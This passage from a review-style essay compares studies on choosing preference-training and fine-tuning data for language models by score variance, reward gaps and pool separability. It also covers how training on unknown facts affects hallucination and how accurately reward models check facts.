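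The SimPO runs themselves may be the cause. Training on a random third of the data barely improved the student's score, while training on the full dataset raised it to 17.54. Perhaps training at this learning rate has little effect until it passes some threshold. If so, small differences between datasets could produce very large differences in the result. Lee and colleagues also report the best performance during three passes through the data, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate.

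The DPO results are less clear. On Llama, the regions rank in the same order as with SimPO, but the best region does slightly worse than the full dataset. On Mistral, all the trained models score within 0.6 points of one another on AlpacaEval, and the region with low variance and a high mean comes last.

Lee and colleagues repeated one set of Llama experiments with three random seeds. On AlpacaEval, training on examples with low variance and a high mean gave an average score of 16.77, a random third 13.19, low variance with a low mean 11.85, and high variance 8.81. The standard deviations were below 1, so the harm from high variance on this benchmark is unlikely to be luck. On MT-Bench's 10-point scale, however, the high-variance runs averaged slightly higher than the low-variance, high-mean runs, at 5.17 against 5.06. The paper labels these repeat runs SimPO, but the figures closely match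 its DPO column. If the label is a mistake, the paper has no repeat runs for its most striking SimPO result.

The SimPO training records support the idea that wide score gaps are obvious to the student. On examples from the high-variance region, the student usually gave the preferred answer a higher probability by a large margin from the start. On examples from the high-mean region, its accuracy started low and improved steadily.

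### Prompts with a poor worst answer

In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suspect that bad prompts produce answers that are both poor and variable. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore keeps a prompt only if its rejected answer is long enough and scores well enough, and the reward gap is small enough.

Yu and colleagues sampled 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. ArmoRM scored the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt formed the DPO pair. The RIP filter cut each of the three measures at its median, which left 4,538 prompts. Training on these instead of all 20,000 raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 57.8% and the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1, although the abstract gives the Arena-Hard gain as 8.7%. The same thresholds also worked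 for a 70-billion-parameter student, whose Arena-Hard score rose from 70.5 to 82.9. RIP beat unfiltered prompts at every training set size tested, so the gain doesn't come from having less data.

The reward gap contributed only a small part of this. Filtering by just the length and score of the rejected answer gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 42.3 on Arena-Hard. Adding the gap raised these to 57.8% and 43.1, though the AlpacaEval win rate without length control rose more, from 52.9% to 57.2%.

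Yu and colleagues also filtered the prompts by each measure alone, and compared the trained students by ArmoRM's average score for their answers to a validation set. Training on all the prompts gave a score of 0.18305. Keeping the half with the largest gaps lowered it to 0.17993, and keeping the half with the smallest gaps raised it to 0.18542. Narrowing that half to the quarter with the smallest gaps gave 0.18405, still better than using all the prompts. Keeping the 40% of prompts with the highest-scoring rejected answers gave 0.18797, which was about twice as large an improvement as the best gap filter produced.

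The gap was also a poor detector of bad prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged 31.59% of the original prompts to be low quality. After filtering by gap, 26.50% of the remaining prompts were still low quality, compared with 7.89% after filtering by the rejected answer's score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps aren't necessarily bad. Many are technical software questions that leave out details. The two OpenCV prompts near the top of CrowdSelect's separability ranking are similar, except that they specify exact versions.

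In one variant, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct judged the answers, grading each ten times on a scale from 0 to 10. The best filter was strict, keeping only prompts on which the worst of the 64 answers averaged at least 8 and the gap was at most 1. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 40.1% to 44.3%, but Arena-Hard only from 41.1 to 42.5.

### Small gaps in a model's own preferences

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, from August 2025, is also often read as support for closely matched answers. Its method uses no outside scores and calculates how much preference training raised or lowered a model's probability of giving each answer. This change is the answer's implicit reward, and the implicit reward gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap and uses them to train a different student.

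The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four preference datasets. The student scored 2.57% before training.

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

Training on the selected pairs beat training on random ones on all four datasets, by an average of 1.1 points. It also roughly matched or beat training on the full datasets, but on Skywork so did training on a random tenth. In a second experiment, reward models trained on the selected pairs were also more accurate than those trained on random pairs, but training on all the pairs gave higher overall accuracy for three of the four datasets.

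The paper's gradient argument doesn't explain this benefit, because it is about the student's own gap. The gaps used for selection come from another model and don't determine the student's gradient.

The ranking also uses signed gaps, so a gap of −3 comes before a gap of 0. The first pairs selected are those where the selecting model scores the rejected answer higher. If such pairs make up more than a tenth of the dataset, they fill the whole selection and leave no room for near-ties. The experiment may therefore show the value of pairs whose labels contradict an already trained model's scores, rather than the value of pairs whose answers are similar in quality.

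A small implicit gap is in any case compatible with a large reward gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two in a measure they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |\Delta r| - |\Delta \hat r_\theta|$$

Here Δ*r* is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and Δ*r̂_θ* is the same difference in the student's implicit rewards. The value is high when the reward model's difference is large and the student's is still small. Because DPO's implicit rewards all start at zero, the researchers use SimPO's, which are β times the average log-probability per token. β therefore sets how much weight the student's difference gets.

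The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the student favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the difference would be 11.7, and the pair would look exceptionally valuable. With them, the difference is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

Huang and colleagues trained two students on the top 40% of pairs by each measure. Selecting for large reward gaps or for small implicit gaps worked better than a random 40%. Selecting for alignment potential worked best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard. So the student's uncertainty and the clarity of the label seem to help separately. But researchers don't agree that small implicit gaps are good. *Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between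 implicit and external gaps, and proposes ranking a pair lower if *either* gap is small.

### Why the findings disagree

The table compares the main results. "Wide" means that prompts or pairs with a larger spread of scores gave better results, and "narrow" means that those with a smaller spread did.

| Study | Source of the answers | Scorer | Training | Better spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Student, 5 per prompt | Skywork | DPO | Wide |
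| Huang and colleagues | Student | ArmoRM | Mainly SimPO | Wide |
| Li and colleagues | 19 models | Reward model | DPO, SimPO, ORPO | Wide on Arena-Hard, mixed on MT-Bench |
| He and colleagues | 17 models, 5 per prompt | Llama or Qwen, 0–9 | DPO | Narrow |
| Lee and colleagues | Pool of 17, 4 per prompt | Three kinds | SimPO, DPO | Mostly narrow, with a high mean |
| Yu and colleagues, WildChat | Student, 64 per prompt | ArmoRM | DPO | Narrow |
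| Yu and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 10 models, 2 per prompt | Human ratings | DPO | Narrow |

The source of the answers, whether many models or the student, can't explain the disagreement, because both sides include experiments with each source. For example, the WildChat experiment used the student's own answers, best-against-worst pairs and DPO, as the PVar experiments did, yet narrow gaps worked better.

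It can still matter which model wrote which answer. He et al. tried pairs in which the preferred answer always came from another model and the rejected one always came from the student. The student trained on these pairs averaged 15.88 on three benchmarks, below its 16.87 before preference training, while a balanced mixture gave 29.39. They suspect that the student learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of how good the answer was. On prompts that separate strong models from weak ones, strong models write most of the preferred answers, so a student might learn the same shortcut, though nobody has tested this.

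How researchers draw each pair explains a little more of the difference between studies. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 64 answers are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.3 for five answers. Perhaps the ideal gap is just wide enough for a reliable label. If so, the wider half of the gaps in one study could be close to the ideal, while the wider half in another is far above it. Both He and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that moderately small gaps did better than the smallest ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

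But two results count against this as the main explanation. Yu and colleagues narrowed the gaps without dropping any prompts, by rejecting an answer a quarter of the way up the ranking instead of the worst one. The validation score rose only from 0.1830 to 0.1842, while the full RIP filter reached 0.1898. In the oracle study by Wibisono and colleagues, the widest gaps worked best even though the labels contained no errors.

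The training objective doesn't determine the direction either, since DPO and SimPO each appear on both sides. The objective does seem to affect the size of the differences, as in the Llama experiments on the Alignment Data Map.

Differences between scorers are harder to rule out. Narrow spreads did better with reward models, language model judges and human ratings, so no single scorer produced that result. Studies on both sides also used ArmoRM. But the scales are not comparable. Half the best-against-worst gaps on WildChat were below 0.042 on ArmoRM's scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a preference of 51%. Scores on such a narrow scale can't be read as Bradley–Terry rewards, and a "large" gap in one study may have no equivalent in another. No study has rescored one set of answers on both a wide and a narrow scale and compared wide with narrow gaps under each, so it is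 unknown how much the difference in scales contributes.

The best-supported explanation is that low variance is often a proxy for good answers. On a scale with fixed ends, a very high mean limits the variance. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the variance is at most *m*(1 − *m*). With five whole-number grades from 0 to 9, a prompt with a variance above 3 can have a mean of at most 8, which requires four 9s and a 4. A low-variance prompt can have any mean up to 9. Selecting for low variance therefore tends to remove prompts with a very poor answer.

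Several experiments indicate that the quality of the answers matters more than the closeness of their scores. In one, He and colleagues compared sets of pairs with the same distribution of gaps but different absolute scores. Training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less, a bigger difference than any they found between gap sizes. In RIP, the score of the rejected answer was a better filter than the gap. The Alignment Data Map shows little benefit from low variance when the mean score is low, except with DPO on Llama. Selecting for low variance still added 1.07 points in the *AIR* recipe after the filters for gap and quality, so it may have some value of its own.

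This could also explain why wide gaps worked better elsewhere. When a capable student writes all the answers to a reasonably clean set of prompts, even its worst attempt is usually acceptable, and a wide gap mainly makes the label more reliable. In a pool with weak or malfunctioning models, or on messy prompts such as those in WildChat, a wide gap more often means that one answer is bad. The PVar results don't fit this explanation neatly, because high PVar also worked better on Chatbot Arena prompts, which, like WildChat's, come from real users. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by grouping prompts by mean score and comparing high with low variance within each group.

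## Knowledge datasets

Factual questions seem well suited to separability. Asked for the capital of Belize's Toledo District, a model either gives the right name or doesn't, and larger models get more such questions right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text preceding it. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor could supply when asked fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The larger of these two models must therefore be ahead on at least 83% of the facts on which they differ, so a spread of scores should usually reflect differences in ability.

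The link is weaker for strong models, which can't always retrieve the facts they store. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed on roughly a quarter to a third when the questions changed the wording or reversed the direction. They failed most often on rare facts. In a pool of such models, selecting by separability would mostly pick facts that are hard to retrieve.

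### Which facts the criterion picks

With right-or-wrong scoring, separability is *p*(1 − *p*), so the highest-ranked facts are those that about half the models get right. The table applies this to the 19 models in the CrowdSelect pool, with the simplifying assumption that a model gets a fact right whenever it is large enough. The last two columns exclude the seven models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

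| Smallest model that knows the fact | Know it, of 19 | Separability | Know it, of 12 | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 17 | 0.09 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 billion | 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 70 billion | 5 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 405 billion | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.08 |

Dropping the small models moves the variance peak from facts that a 9-billion-parameter model can recall to facts that only the 70-billion class can recall, although neither the facts nor their usefulness has changed.

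Guessing can give a multiple-choice question high separability even when none of the models can answer it. If all 19 models guess independently among four options, the expected separability is about 0.18, or 71% of the maximum. Questions without options largely avoid this problem.

### A claim without a direct test

Li and colleagues recommend separability for "knowledge remembering", but they don't test it on a knowledge dataset. They evaluate their student models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and neither measures factual recall separately. Two of MT-Bench's categories, with 20 of its 80 questions, do cover knowledge, but the paper reports only overall scores. The questions are also open-ended, so a well-organised explanation with a wrong date can still get a good grade.

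The selected prompts tend to call for facts. Four of the five prompts that the full CrowdSelect method ranks highest are about the GD-ROM disc format, the Oz books, remote American ski resorts and demolished buildings in New York. Good answers to these contain many names and dates, but the paper doesn't report any check of their accuracy.

### Training on facts the student lacks

The students in CrowdSelect have 3 billion parameters, and the top-ranked fact in either pool in the table above is one that a model of that size doesn't know. Training on the best answer in the pool would therefore mean teaching the student a new fact. There is evidence that SFT is a poor way to do this, and that it can damage what the model already knows.

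Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the best-known experiment, using Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question with 10 different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave four categories:

- Highly known: the most probable answer was always right.
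- Maybe known: it was right with some sets of examples but not others.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but some random samples were.
- Unknown: all 170 answers were wrong.

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had barely lowered its test accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

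Across all their training runs, a straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. Accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional tenth of the training set that consists of unknown facts the model has learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from training, although the slope there was only −3.0. Learning where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

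That result came from one model answering short questions, but later studies found similar effects elsewhere. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they trained the same model only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

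They trace the loss to interference between similar names. In one experiment, they taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others named with random codes. With a million new facts of each kind, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by no more than 4 for the codes. They treat each fact as a link from the model's internal representation of a subject to an answer, so that teaching a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to how much the two subjects' representations overlap. Knowledge datasets are full of real names that resemble other real names, so training on them should also reduce accuracy on facts the model already knows.

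The same study reduces this forgetting with self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the student's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the student still learned almost as many of the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the peak accuracy on known facts, but only 2.6 points below the untrained model. Self-distillation ended 3.1 points above the untrained model. So learning new facts need not cause forgetting, and the net loss on ordinary data may be small. However, CrowdSelect uses standard SFT, without this penalty.

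Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split answers written by volunteers into separate claims and used repeated questions to find out which ones Qwen3-4B could already recall. It could recall 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. They then rewrote the answers to contain different shares of known claims, keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. The table shows how the trained models did when asked to describe 500 people (Biography) and 500 people, places and other things (WildHalu).

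| Known share of the claims | Biography, claims supported | Biography, refusals | WildHalu, claims supported | WildHalu, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Training only on known claims made the models more accurate, partly because they made fewer claims. On Biography, the number of supported claims fell from 4,268 with half the training claims known to 2,679 with all of them known. Going from half unknown to entirely unknown made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear trend. The answers in the entirely unknown group were shorter, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable.

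One answer can mix claims a student model has already learned with claims it hasn't. For example, the student may have learned what a GD-ROM is but still lack half the details in the pool's best answer about it. This matters for CrowdSelect because separability is a single number for the whole prompt, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of claims.

Li and colleagues make only three passes through their 1,000 examples. If the timing found with PaLM 2-S carried over, their students would learn few of the new facts, which would limit the harm but also much of the supposed benefit. But it may not carry over, since the small Qwen model that Kaplan and colleagues trained was already learning new facts after one or two passes.

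### Facts the student half knows

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time, with the same number of examples in each. The table gives accuracy on the full set of test questions.

| Training facts | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

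Training worked best on "maybe known" facts, which the model got right only some of the time. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on other maybe known facts from 60.1% to 69.9% and barely lowered accuracy on highly known ones. It seems to have made the model better at retrieving what it had already stored.

This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' distinction between facts a model lacks and facts it can't retrieve. When reasoning models were allowed to think before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The researchers suggest post-training for retrieval failures and more or better pretraining for missing facts, but they didn't train any models to test this.

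Separability gives the same score, 0.25, to any two facts that half the pool knows, even if the student answers one of them correctly half the time and the other never. Telling them apart requires questioning the student. If *q* is the share of its answers to a question that are correct, *q*(1 − *q*) is highest for facts it gets right half the time. Like PVar, this quantity measures variation within the student, and for factual questions it seems a better guide to what is worth training on than variation across the pool.

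A few samples aren't enough to call a fact unknown. A student that gets a question right 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in 35% of cases, and thirty times in a row in 4%. The questions should also come with varied wording or examples, since Gekhman and colleagues found that using fewer than ten sets of examples labeled more answerable questions as unknown. Sampling short answers from a small model takes little compute, particularly if the list has already been cut to a few thousand questions using the pool's scores. Some existing methods filter on the student's knowledge without using a pool. For example, *NOVA*, as described in *PRISM* (2026), selects instruction data by how familiar the model is with it.

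Facts that the student doesn't know can still be useful if their training answers are changed. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. A high-separability fact that the student never gets right might be a reasonable candidate for this treatment, since correct answers from other models in the pool suggest that the question is sound.

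### Reward models as fact checkers

All of this assumes the scorer can distinguish true answers from false ones. On the 475 factual prompts in the reward model test by Malik and colleagues, the two Skywork models that scored the CrowdSelect data picked the accurate answer 69.9% and 73.7% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The best model tested reached 87.2%. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, so the test probably leaves out many errors that are hard for a language model to detect.

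Differences in style can make correct answers harder to identify. *RM-Bench* (2024) compares correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that the correct answer has the plainer style in the hard cases. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on these cases. Those models date from 2024, as do the ones used for CrowdSelect.

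Rewards built for factual accuracy have flaws too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several. One rewarded irrelevant true claims as much as relevant ones, so a model could raise its score with filler. Another rewarded brevity.

Suppose two of five models answer a factual question correctly, two confidently give a wrong answer, and one answers "I don't know". Scoring against the correct answer would give 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a variance of 0.24. A reward model that favors fluency and confidence might give 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, for a variance of 4. All of that variance comes from the "I don't know". Four answers tie for the best score, so the one that becomes the training example is as likely to be false as true.

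The first of the five prompts that CrowdSelect lists as most difficult asks which singer-songwriter is known for the hits "Swallowed in the Sea", "Wolfgang Amadeus!" and "Skinyalong", and offers Thom Yorke, Brandon Boyd, Dave Matthews and Frank Ocean as options. The first title is a song by Coldplay, whose singer isn't among the options, and the other two titles look invented. The printed answer, presumably the best-scoring of the 19, begins "I think I have the answer: (a) Thom Yorke!" and then correctly describes Yorke's role in Radiohead. A student model trained on it would learn to give a confident answer to a question that has none.

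The pool's average score on this prompt was low, so the reward model scored most of the answers poorly, but the highest-scoring answer was still false. Separability usually excludes such prompts. But if a few models had objected to the question and the reward model had scored the objections very differently, this prompt could have ranked high on separability too.

Li and colleagues also print a longer example, on ways to generate electricity without a turbine. According to the answer, fuel cells split water, but they actually combine hydrogen and oxygen to make it. The answer also lists capacitors, which only store electricity. The layout is tidy, with numbered headings and a "how it works" line for each method.

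### Questions with checkable answers

A question with a short, known answer avoids most of these problems. The scorer only has to compare the model's answer with the key, so tone and length hardly matter. The training answer can come from the key instead of from whichever model sounded best, and the key can also be used to measure how often the student is right. However, scoring against a simple key gives "I don't know" and a false answer the same zero, so anyone who cares about false statements should record the two separately.

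Good questions of this kind take work to produce. Calderon and colleagues started with 5,000 candidate facts and kept about 2,200, dropping every fact for which any question was unclear or had more than one possible answer. Grading was easier, and graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of the answers. Longer answers need a procedure like the one Becker and colleagues used for evaluation, which splits each answer into claims and looks for evidence on each, and every step can introduce errors.

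A dataset with an answer key would also allow a direct test of the claim about knowledge. A researcher could take facts that the student gets right equally often, divide them into those with high and low variance across the pool, and train one copy of the student on each group and another on a random mixture. The test questions should cover other half-known facts, as well as facts the student already knew well, to detect forgetting. If the copy trained on high-variance facts did no better than the one trained on the random mixture, the student's own answers would be enough to choose the questions, without running the other 19 models.
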